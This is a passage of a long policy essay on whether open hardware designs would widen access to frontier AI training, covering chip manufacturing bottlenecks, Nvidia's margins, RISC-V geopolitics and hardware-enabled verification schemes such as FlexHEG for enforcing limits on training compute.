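| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Howard says doubling times might shorten because developers already use AI to improve models' structure, training data and training methods, and those with the full model can do this better than outsiders. Popular services also collect usage data that helps improve the next version. He concludes that governments should not exclude outsiders from this process. But the same process is a problem for his remedy, because the leader can start on the next model before outsiders have finished learning from the last one.

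Sharing hardware designs would be slower than sharing models because someone has to manufacture the chips, and Epoch AI allows three to six months for installation alone. At a three-month doubling time, that wait would put a follower behind by a factor of two to four, even if the leader published the design the day its own chips began to work.

Buterin's reply in *Balance of Power* is to make knowledge spread faster than the lead can grow. There is some evidence that this happens with models today, which for now prevents a runaway lead. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that developers earn back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

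Followers have been copying the leaders' methods, but the hardware trend is less reassuring, as the largest owners' share of the world's AI compute has grown over the same period. If methods continue to matter most, their spread can keep the gap between leaders and followers small. But if AI systems begin to do most of the research, the number of chips running them could matter more, and published knowledge would do less to narrow the gap.

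### Wider access also arms attackers

Equal access to a weapon can be worse than unequal access. *I support it only if it's open source* itself points out that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but almost certainly kill billions of people. AI that could help design a pathogen raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

Published model weights would probably help a small criminal group more than a published chip design would, because the group could rent chips to run the weights but could not manufacture a processor. A state that cannot buy advanced chips but has its own factories might gain more from the chip design.

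Buterin doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist, though many people conclude that they should control dangerous technology. The most dangerous uses are often military, and he notes that the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. He suggests that people consider not developing a technology at all if it is too dangerous to tolerate without strict gatekeepers.

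He calls his positive answer d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and making them available to everyone so that safety does not depend on a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines an outbreak in 2042. People carry air testers that receive a software update for the new virus, and buildings already have good filtration. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months.

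This story is not a forecast, but it shows that wider access is safe if defence is easier than attack, or if people can make it so. Buterin criticises supporters of decentralised AI who neglect defence. Where attack is easier, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a strong party that offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. Spreading powerful machines without defences could therefore lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

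Howard is more optimistic about the balance because, he argues, most people are not malicious and more of them would use powerful models to protect than to destroy. Experts in computer security and biological weapons could use the same models to find weak points before an attacker did. His example is a benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen. Securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers. The weakness in this reply is that defenders would have to secure every printer before an attacker used an unprotected one.

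The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for the defences to be ready. In response, he supports legal liability for harm, starting with users. He also raises the idea of making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI took it over to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would accept a temporary, centrally imposed cut in the world's available compute, even though he argues for spreading technology.

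Barak warns about the opposite mistake, giving up too much liberty in response to a real threat. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, yet people later judged that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. He supports safeguards but wants evidence both about the risks and about whether the safeguards work. His examples show that a real threat does not justify every response to it, but they are less useful for a threat that could kill millions before anyone had time to reconsider.

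### Who would coordinate the spread?

Many small AI owners would still have to settle some matters together. Alex Chalmers makes this point in *When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay criticising activists who want communities to own AI infrastructure and use it for small, specialised models. Somebody would have to pay for and maintain the compute, set technical standards, settle disputes about data, and protect the projects from richer companies. Chalmers argues that communities cannot do all this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, the technical capacity and the legal authority. He borrows Karl Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process itself has to be centralised.

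Frontier training, which developers prefer to do in one place, currently fits that description. A cooperative of a thousand universities could own a single frontier data centre, but someone would still have to decide whose model to train first.

Chalmers argues for dividing control among several bodies rather than giving it to a single controller. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water for generations. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes between them. The higher body sets the basic rules and leaves daily decisions to the farmers. For AI, he would leave most questions to bodies with relevant knowledge, such as medical associations. States, acting alone or together, would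 decide a few, including the security of frontier models' weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

He concedes that none of this would change who makes frontier models, but it would give other institutions power over how people use them. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public purchaser could decline to buy the tool. Developers would have to satisfy many bodies, so they could not get their way by influencing one regulator. This would make the ability to check AI more equal without requiring wider access to hardware. One reader of the essay objected that such bodies have their own interests. Taxi drivers, for example, might call a technology unsafe because it threatened their jobs.

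Buterin's mandated diffusion also needs a higher authority, since someone has to compel the leading companies to share. Yet he distrusts gatekeepers partly because national governments would control them. He observes that a government may have reason to secure equal access among its own citizens, but no powerful body has a mandate to secure it between countries. The United States could order Nvidia to open its chip designs to every American manufacturer and still forbid their export. That would make American companies more equal with one another without narrowing their lead over the rest of the world.

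## Would published chip designs let more people train frontier models?

Publishing a chip's design would save other companies design work and licence fees, but they would still have to get the chip manufactured. For AI chips, the worst shortages and most of the production costs are in memory, packaging and factories. This table covers a chip from the commands it can carry out to the software that runs on it.

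| Step | What is open today | What openness removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Licence fees and the owner's veto | Designing the processor |
| Logic design (RTL) | Some processors and accelerators, such as Occamy's cores and CORE-ET | Design labour | Testing, updates and parts under other firms' licences |
| Layout | Design software | Software fees | Fitting the design to one factory's process |
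| Process design kit | Kits for 55 to 180 nanometres | Secrecy agreements | Permission to use the advanced kits |
| Masks, the templates for printing each layer | Shared orders on older processes | Most of the cost of a small order | A full set for each advanced chip |
| Fabrication | Nothing a buyer could copy | Nothing | A place in the factory's queue |
| High-bandwidth memory | The interface standard | Very little | A contract with one of three suppliers |
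| Packaging | A kit for an older process | Some software fees | Scarce capacity at TSMC |
| Interconnect | Board and rack designs | Mechanical and electrical design labour | Network chips and cables |
| Software | PyTorch and several compilers | Much of the programming | Tuning the code for each new chip |

### RISC-V inside closed chips

RISC-V lets companies design chips without a licence from Arm. As Gwennap explains in *RISC-V Is The New AI*, Arm rarely offers licences to design compatible processors, charges millions of dollars for them and generally forbids changes to its instruction set. RISC-V users pay no fee and can add instructions. This helps a start-up, but a $5 million licence would be only about 0.1% of the $4.3 billion that the chips in the earlier training run would cost.

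Nvidia already uses RISC-V in its closed products. It shipped over a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), and a typical chip has between 10 and 40 of them. These small processors manage functions such as power, security and memory. One type translates general commands from the host computer into detailed settings for the rest of the chip. Other circuits do the heavy arithmetic for AI, and Nvidia keeps their designs secret.

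Meta puts RISC-V closer to the arithmetic. Each processing element of its MTIA 300 chip has two RISC-V cores beside a separate engine for multiplying matrices, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). Meta developed these chips with Broadcom and has not made them open hardware. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta licensed the RISC-V cores in an early MTIA chip from the design firm Andes, so Meta did not get its processor design free with the instruction set. Nvidia and Meta were already rich when they adopted RISC-V, so their use of it doesn't show that it helps newcomers.

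### CORE-ET, an accelerator with public logic

CORE-ET goes further than RISC-V because its RTL is public too. It derives from the ET-SoC-1, a chip by the start-up Esperanto Technologies. Ainekko, also known as Nekko, bought Esperanto's designs and announced in October 2025 that it was publishing RTL, emulation tools and programming interfaces (Ainekko, 2025). The OpenHW Foundation has since taken on CORE-ET as a project under a permissive licence, which lets companies build closed products from it. Jon Peddie Research noted that the release would exclude modules licensed from other firms, such as the controllers for PCIe, the standard connection between a chip and its host computer. Anyone making the complete original chip would have to license or replace those modules.

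Esperanto designed the ET-SoC-1 for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and intended it for inference, not training. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At The ET-SoC-1* (2021) describes 1,088 small cores that share a power budget of about 20 watts. Their theoretical peak is 139 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or nearly 35 trillion on 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it would take some 4.1 million ET-SoC-1 chips to match the 145,000 H100s in the earlier example. The chips themselves would need only about 83 megawatts, but connecting them would be difficult because each has only a narrow PCIe link to the outside.

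The current project, CORE-ET, is even further from frontier training, and could succeed without giving anyone a new way to train a large model. It combines the RISC-V cores with MRAM, memory that keeps its contents without power. The OpenHW Foundation says engineers are preparing the design for manufacture at 16 nanometres. *CORE-ET Silicon Platform (ETSP)* (Bhandarkar, 2026) proposes using it for AI in robots, drones, factories and farms, where data-centre chips cost too much and use too much power.

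A published design for a top training chip would be more useful, but it would soon be outdated. Meta writes that a chip often reaches production two years after its designers had to predict which models it would run, and the company now aims to ship a new chip about every six months. Someone who copied a finished design could skip much of the design period but would still have to manufacture the chip. Epoch AI assumes about 16 weeks between the fabrication of a processor and the shipment of the finished chip.

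### Layouts, kits and masks

EuroCDP's *Open EDA Tools general version* (2026) found no apparent gaps that would prevent open software from turning RTL into a working digital chip. It also found that the software could better support advanced manufacturing processes and the extra circuits that help a factory test each chip.

However, a developer doesn't need every step to be open. Most open-source hardware is open only at the design level (Gürkaynak, 2026, *Five cases to show why open-source-HW is essential for modern SoC design*). Gürkaynak's group, the PULP project, has made open designs with commercial software, closed process design kits, or both. A company with a published accelerator design could do the same at TSMC if TSMC accepted it as a customer.

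Open design kits have let more people make simple chips. In 2020, Google and the manufacturer SkyWater released SKY130, a kit for a 130-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries followed with GF180MCU, for 180 nanometres. Google then paid for shared production runs. Its *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023) reports that by November 2023 these runs had produced 360 of the more than 600 designs submitted from 19 countries. Prices have since come within reach of hobbyists. In 2026, wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 2* offered 1,000 chips of about 20 square millimetres each for $7,500, and customers could keep their designs secret.

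Shared runs are cheap partly because customers split the cost of the masks, according to *Manufacturing* in the GF180MCU PDK documentation. Sharing masks would not help a frontier developer much, because its order would be large enough to need a full set and it could spread the cost over many chips. Even if a set for an advanced process cost $30 million, it would add only about $200 to the cost of each of 145,000 chips.

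The open kits are for processes much too old to make a competitive AI chip. The most advanced comes from the Chinese company ICsprout, which released a 55-nanometre kit in October 2025 with help from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nvidia's B200 is made on a 4-nanometre-class process and has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each. Each die has 40 times the area of a wafer.space chip and packs far more transistors into each square millimetre.

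### Factories, memory and packaging

The logic that a published design would describe accounts for a small part of the cost of manufacturing an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the high-bandwidth memory costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. The processor dies, which contain the logic, account for less than 15% of the total, or under $960. In late 2025, memory made up 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips, and logic dies made up 13%, according to Epoch AI.

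Suppose a newcomer with a free design wanted 145,000 chips like the B200. About 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a 12-inch silicon wafer, and Epoch AI's best guess is that 60% of them work. Each chip uses two dies, so the newcomer would need about 7,600 wafers. These would cost around $130 million and make up only about 0.2% of the advanced wafers available for chips shipped in 2025.

TSMC, which does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, could refuse the order, but it would probably have the capacity to fill it. The four large designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, while much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. A newcomer could have bought some of that supply by outbidding those customers. This may become harder as AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process and take up more of the supply.

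Memory would be a bigger obstacle. The same 145,000 chips would need about 28 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, worth roughly $420 million. This is only 1.3% of the amount sold for that year's chips, but the four designers bought over 90% of the total. The main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are all effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

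Nvidia has already secured much of its future supply. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A newcomer would have to outbid Nvidia or persuade a supplier to expand, and publishing the processor's design would not help with either.

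The chip's maker must then join the processor and memory. TSMC does this for the leading AI chips by placing them side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. This step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded, but the four designers still take 80–85% of its capacity for this step. Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* presents an open software kit from the German research institute IHP for designing packages that combine several pieces of silicon. The kit works with IHP's 130-nanometre process, so it could help a university learn the technique but could not replace TSMC's production line.

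Packaging also takes manufacturing skill that design files do not convey. If a package fails its test, the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside it, which cost about $3,800 for a B200. Epoch AI estimates that between 65% and 95% of packages work. The dies and memory cost about $4,000 per working chip at 95%, and about $5,800 at 65%. A less experienced manufacturer could therefore pay much more to build the same design.

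### Racks, networks and software

The Open Compute Project offers the best example of published designs in use at large AI data centres. Meta builds its MTIA servers and racks to the project's standards so that they fit easily into its data centres. Three successive MTIA generations use the same chassis, rack and network equipment, so Meta can replace the chips without designing a new rack. Nvidia has also contributed board and rack designs to the project.

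Smaller chip companies can benefit too. Esperanto designed the ET-SoC-1 to fit one of the project's standard modules, and planned to put six of the chips on a card that follows a published design and plugs into a published server. It could then offer its chip to data-centre owners without persuading them to buy an unfamiliar machine. Published designs make AI chips easier to sell in this way, but a developer training a frontier model still has to buy very many of them.

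The published rack designs leave out the chips that send data through the cables. Meta builds network components into its MTIA chips and has written its own software to coordinate traffic between the chips. A company that copied only the rack would have to buy or develop equivalent networking hardware and software.

Open software has probably done more than published chip designs to reduce dependence on Nvidia. Many developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, and switching to another company's chip can mean rewriting their code. PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, hides many of the differences between chips. Meta says its models can run on both Nvidia-style processors and its own MTIA chips without special rewrites. To do this, it adapted open compilers and wrote much of the lower-level software itself. Another company could reuse the open parts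 but would still have to tune them to its own chip.

### The most a free design could save

At most, a free design would eliminate the chip seller's entire gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and 75.0% in the quarter before, according to the company. Removing a 75% margin would cut the cost of a $30,000 chip to $7,500, and the 145,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $1.1 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

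| What the buyer stops paying | Price per chip | Price of 145,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $4.3 billion |
| Nvidia's operating profit, 66% of revenue | $10,100 | $1.5 billion |
| A gross margin of 71.5%, which Nvidia expects next quarter | $8,550 | $1.2 billion |
| A gross margin of 75% | $7,500 | $1.1 billion |
| A gross margin of 80%, Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 alone | $6,000 | $0.9 billion |

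The operating-profit row is more realistic because Nvidia's gross margin also pays for research, chip design and software. Users of a free design would have to fund similar work on the next chip, or wait for someone else to publish a design. If they spent the same share of revenue on this work as Nvidia does, the price of the 145,000 chips would fall to about $1.5 billion.

Actual savings would probably be smaller still. The companies selling the open chip would want a profit, and memory suppliers could take part of the saving by raising their prices while memory is scarce. AMD, Google and Amazon already have designs that compete with Nvidia's, yet Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue as gross margin. Those rival designs are closed, however, so each owner can set its own price. If many firms could sell the same open chip, they might compete more strongly, provided they could all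 get the parts.

Chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which is $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site with 145,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $7.3 billion. Taking $22,500 off the price of every chip would lower that to $4.0 billion, a reduction of 45% instead of 75%. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the chips at New Carlisle cost as much as those in the example.

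Even so, a saving of $3 billion could bring in some new developers. The smallest company on Howard's list, with $7 billion in annual revenue, would spend about 16% of that on the chips, down from 61%. A medium-sized state might also be willing to pay the lower price. But if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run will need four times as much compute within about ten months, and a newcomer using the same chips will again have to pay $4.3 billion.

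Some large companies already avoid paying Nvidia's margin, as Google does with its TPUs, which Broadcom helps to supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A free design could give smaller buyers a similar alternative, but they would lack Google's purchasing power when buying memory and packaging.

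### Why China wants RISC-V

A government can order its companies to stop selling chips or design software to a rival, but it can't easily withdraw an open standard such as RISC-V, which anyone may download and use. Reuters' *AI's 2026 dark horse will be open-standard chips* cites a 2024 Chinese government report that calls geopolitical neutrality RISC-V's biggest advantage. Alibaba, Huawei, Chinese state bodies and research institutions linked to the military are all developing RISC-V chips. Alibaba launched a RISC-V processor for data-centre servers in early 2025.

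Chinese organisations also help decide how the standard develops. According to Chinese state media, they make up half of the 23 premier members of RISC-V International, which is based in Switzerland. Premier members hold influential seats on its board and technical committees.

Some American politicians see RISC-V as a way around US power over chip technology. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties, including Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, urged the Biden administration to act because they feared that China was using open collaboration with American engineers to build up its chip industry and modernise its military. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V.

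Opponents reply that the specification is already public, so such a rule would mainly keep Americans from working on it. American companies gain from taking part. Nvidia, for example, proposed a security feature that RISC-V International adopted and other members now use. If American engineers withdrew, Chinese members would have more influence over future versions, or the standard could split into incompatible ones. Peddie's *RISC-V becomes AI hardware's open foundation* also names fragmentation as the main risk for RISC-V and notes that national industrial policy increasingly shapes its adoption.

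The opponents are right that no licence rule can take the existing standard back from China. The politicians have a stronger case about unpublished knowledge, such as how to build a fast processor that uses the standard, because American engineers could still withhold it. Withholding it might slow Chinese companies, but it would also make cooperation harder for everyone else.

Neither outcome would much change who can train a frontier model in the next few years. RISC-V mainly offers China a substitute for Arm's and Intel's instruction sets, but Chinese developers have a much greater shortage of advanced memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. The United States could cut off the supply because only a few companies make this memory, in factories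 that governments can regulate.

### Have open designs let any newcomers in?

There would be convincing evidence that published designs widen access if a developer outside the leading group, unable to afford or obtain closed chips, trained a near-frontier model on chips with a public logic design. Those chips would also have to be made by a company other than the original designer. Several manufacturers selling the same open training chip at falling prices would be weaker evidence. No example of either is publicly known.

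None of the nearest cases shows published chip designs helping new developers train frontier models. Meta trains large models and uses RISC-V, but its chips are closed and it was already a leading developer. CORE-ET is open, but its developers want to run small models on little power. SKY130 and GF180MCU have brought in many new chip designers, but the chips they make are far too simple for frontier training.

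Open designs have not yet succeeded, but this is weak evidence against them because no company has published a complete, current training chip design for newcomers to try. The shortage of memory and packaging is a better reason to expect little from open designs at present. If suppliers caught up with demand, the lack of a design would become a larger part of what holds newcomers back. Testing open designs would then require a company such as Nvidia or Google to publish a current one, and TSMC and the memory makers to accept orders for it from anyone who could pay.

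## Can open hardware show outsiders what a chip does?

A published chip design could help outsiders check what a chip does, even if it doesn't enable anyone new to train a frontier model. In his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, Buterin argues that openness and verifiability depend on each other.

To judge what a chip does, outsiders need to see its design and check that the finished chip matches it. If a company publishes the design but outsiders cannot compare it with the chip, they have to trust the company that the two match. Examining the chip closely without the design is not enough either, because they might find a circuit with network access and have no way of telling whether it is for maintenance or spying.

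### A published design and the chip in hand

The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang doubts that anyone can practically inspect a modern chip this way. He writes in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that he helped build an open-source laptop and supports open hardware because it shares knowledge. But he considers it exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware, because a published design does not prove that a factory used it to make the chip in a user's hands. A computer also passes through warehouses, couriers and customs before reaching the user. In ten years of managing supply chains, Huang dealt with fake parts and undisclosed substitutions by suppliers.

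Users can check software much better than hardware. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, has over 25 million lines of code, too many for one person to review. Experts review it and publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. A user can calculate the hash of a downloaded copy just before running it. If it matches the published one, the user can rely on the experts' review.

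Nobody can check a chip by calculating its hash, as they can with software. To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, or use a microscope the size of a building. Someone could also change or replace a chip in the days or months that may pass between inspection and use. Software checks depend on hardware too, because a chip has to calculate the hash.

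Huang's objection is strongest for a person with one computer and no laboratory. A government with a laboratory can do more, because its inspectors can compare the chip with the published design. They can also look for functions that the designer included on purpose, which they would not find by only confirming that a chip matched a secret design.

### Ways to check real chips

Huang's answer is to build devices simple enough to inspect. His Betrusted project is a handheld device for private messages and calls, login codes and digital currency. Users can check the keyboard by holding it up to a light, and the transistors in the display are large enough to see with a cheap microscope. For the processor, Huang chose an FPGA, a chip whose logic the owner sets after manufacture by loading a file. Experts can review that file and users can check their copy, much as they would with software. The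 FPGA was a closed product, but its regular structure makes it easier to examine than an ordinary processor.

A chip for training frontier models has tens of billions of transistors, so it cannot be made this simple, but a small processor that monitors it might be. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose such a monitor in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They would also like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which conflicts with keeping it simple. Even on the older H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 1/192 of the total is more than 400 million. Huang's example of a processor that nobody can practically verify has a billion. A monitor with fewer duties could be much smaller.

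Petrie and Aarne also suggest scanning randomly chosen monitors and comparing the scans with the published design. If a proportion *p* of the chips differ from the design and inspectors scan *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, provided that a scan always reveals a difference. For a 95% chance, inspectors need to scan about 300 chips if 1% differ, or 3,000 if 0.1% do. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the whole stock. If inspectors applied this to the AI chips themselves and destroyed each one they scanned, 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million and 3,000 would cost $90 million. The larger sum is about 2% of the price of the chips in the earlier training example.

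Checking a sample of chips is more useful to a state than to an individual. Huang's user wants to know that one particular device is safe, and checking other devices cannot show that. A state mainly wants to know about thousands of chips. If it fears a hidden switch that could turn off its entire stock, nearly every chip would have to contain the switch, so even a small sample would include chips that have it.

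Another option is to buy the monitor from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on each version and compare the results. With three versions, the system could act on any answer that two of them gave, so no single manufacturer could decide the outcome. A simple monitor would not need the most advanced manufacturing process, so many more factories could make it.

Designers of a monitor could build on existing open designs. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the component that a device relies on to hold secret keys and check its firmware. Caliptra, the open security block for data-centre processors, has a similar role. Huang calls OpenTitan valuable but insufficient by itself, because a secure chip cannot protect a user whose keyboard or screen leaks information. An AI server has an equivalent problem because the AI chip beside the open one is closed. An open monitor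 can sign the readings it receives, but someone still has to ensure that they are complete.

For this reason, Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", a monitor that all data entering or leaving the AI chip would have to pass through. Nobody would then need to trust the chip's own reports. The monitor could replace the network card, which already handles most of the traffic between servers. Amazon already plans to fit its own network cards to Nvidia's NVL72 systems, so a company other than Nvidia could probably supply the monitor.

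Specialists differ in how optimistic they are about checking a whole supply chain. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a verifiable supply chain as within reach. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available techniques and finds that none gives enough protection alone. It recommends combining several, applying the strictest checks to the most important chips, and having neutral bodies do the checking. The two positions are compatible because Flashbots also relies on several lines of research, some of them unfinished.

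### Why rival states would want an open design

If two rival states agreed to limit their training runs, each might want the chips in the other's data centres to provide proof that the other was complying. Both would then have to trust the same hardware-enabled mechanism. If the design were closed, the state that had not built it would have reason to fear a backdoor, a remote switch or false reports in the maker's favour.

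Closed processors with wide-ranging functions are already common. Petrie and Aarne mention the Intel Management Engine, which is in many Intel processors and handles tasks such as theft protection. Intel keeps the engine's code secret and deliberately makes it hard to read. A foreign government might accept this secrecy in an office computer but not in a device that enforces a treaty.

In principle, the states could ask a neutral inspector to examine everything and report only whether each had complied. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find anyone all the major powers trusted that much. Companies have a similar problem with auditors. As IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* points out, a developer may have to hand over its most valuable model for an outside evaluation.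 If the developer refuses, the auditor can't be sure which model produced the results.

An open design would let each state see whether a mechanism included an off-switch and whose approval the switch required, but it would not settle who should have that power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects states that import chips to resist any mechanism that lets a few chip-producing states disable them remotely. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often a model for such plans, works with the consent of its members and cannot turn off their reactors. Publishing the design might therefore not make a government any more willing to accept an off-switch.

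### How a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would work

The most detailed proposal for an open mechanism is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports on it by Petrie and colleagues. Its two main parts are the monitor described above, which Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor, and a secure enclosure.

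1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in the enclosure. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, encrypt them, and sign statements with a secret key.
3. The owner asks it to prove a claim, perhaps because a regulator or treaty requires this. One such claim is that a training run used fewer than a certain number of FLOP.
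4. The guarantee processors on all the chips in the run exchange signed counts, add them up and issue a certificate. The other side learns whether the claim is true but not the exact total, the model's weights or the training method.
5. If the parties want enforcement as well as proof, the processor's firmware can apply rules. It could block a run that exceeded a limit or require safety tests during training.
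6. The parties can change the rules through firmware updates, which take effect only with the agreed signatures. Those might belong to the owner alone or to a quorum of states. A processor could also block its AI chip unless it received an update every three months, for instance.

The processors have to combine their counts because no single chip's count would look unusual, even when the total exceeds the limit. In the earlier example, each of 145,000 chips contributed about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, that total would be five times the limit, and the developer could not get a certificate.

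The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that inspectors could see if anyone had opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that opening it erased the secret keys and perhaps disabled the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for proving what chips did in the past. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive one, because otherwise the owner could break the promise later. The circuit that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

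Only the guarantee processor has to be open. It can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and its makers could publish the design without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets. The aim is to let everyone inspect the approved version without letting any one party change it alone. Open-source hardware licences would also let anyone build a modified version, but the other parties would not have to accept its certificates.

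Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions:

| Method | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into new AI chips or circuit boards | Best security and access to data | Needs the chip designer and takes years |
| Add parts to existing servers | Works with chips that owners already have | Needs closer checks on the added parts |
| Change the firmware of existing components | Needs no new hardware | Only the component's maker can sign the change, and auditors can't easily check closed chips |
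| Run special software on the host computer | Quickest to introduce | Can record what ran, but can't stop the owner from using other software |

The quicker methods rely more on closed hardware, so a mechanism that states could adopt soon would reassure them less than an open design should. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with such a mechanism anyway. The states could share its design documents, let each other's experts question every suspicious choice, take sample components apart, and use the findings to design a replacement.

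They also acknowledge limits to what any chip can show. A guarantee processor might establish that a model searched a program for security flaws, but not whether the user meant to repair or exploit them. Inspections and ordinary intelligence work would still be necessary.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari reviewed the literature up to 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that require research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

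| Mechanism | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites in person | Deployable | Needs no new technology |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term | Could use security features already in the H100 |
| Signed reports from existing security features | Near-term | Sold to protect cloud customers' data |
| Signed reports that rival states could rely on | Requires R&D | Existing features were not built for this |
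| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D | The H100 has counters, but for debugging |
| FlexHEG certificates | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | A detailed circuit design exists |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

The location check, which shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, is the most advanced of the new functions. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also lists the method among those governments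 could introduce with existing technology, though they do not yet use it to enforce export controls.

Existing security features come closer to showing outsiders what a chip does. The H100 can isolate a customer's work from the machine's owner and produce a signed report of how the chip is set up. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this did not yet work across many chips, though Nvidia had said a later generation would support it. The feature was therefore better suited to checking small jobs than frontier training.

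FlexHEG would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a function to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip designers began in January 2027, the transition would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar forecast of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for widespread use.

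The proposal's original timetable looks unrealistic. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, at an extra cost of perhaps 1–2% of a data centre. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, a small part of the full design. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed a related device as a future project. It would enclose a powerful AI chip in a tamper-resistant module that allowed only inference. Engineers would also need a stricter standard for such modules, because the main existing one, FIPS 140-3, was not written with hostile states in mind.

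Supporters are more confident that the idea can work than that it will be ready in time. Petrie and colleagues are sure that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years. Its suggested scheme would use special-purpose hardware and a separate data centre that both sides have checked, so states would not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips.

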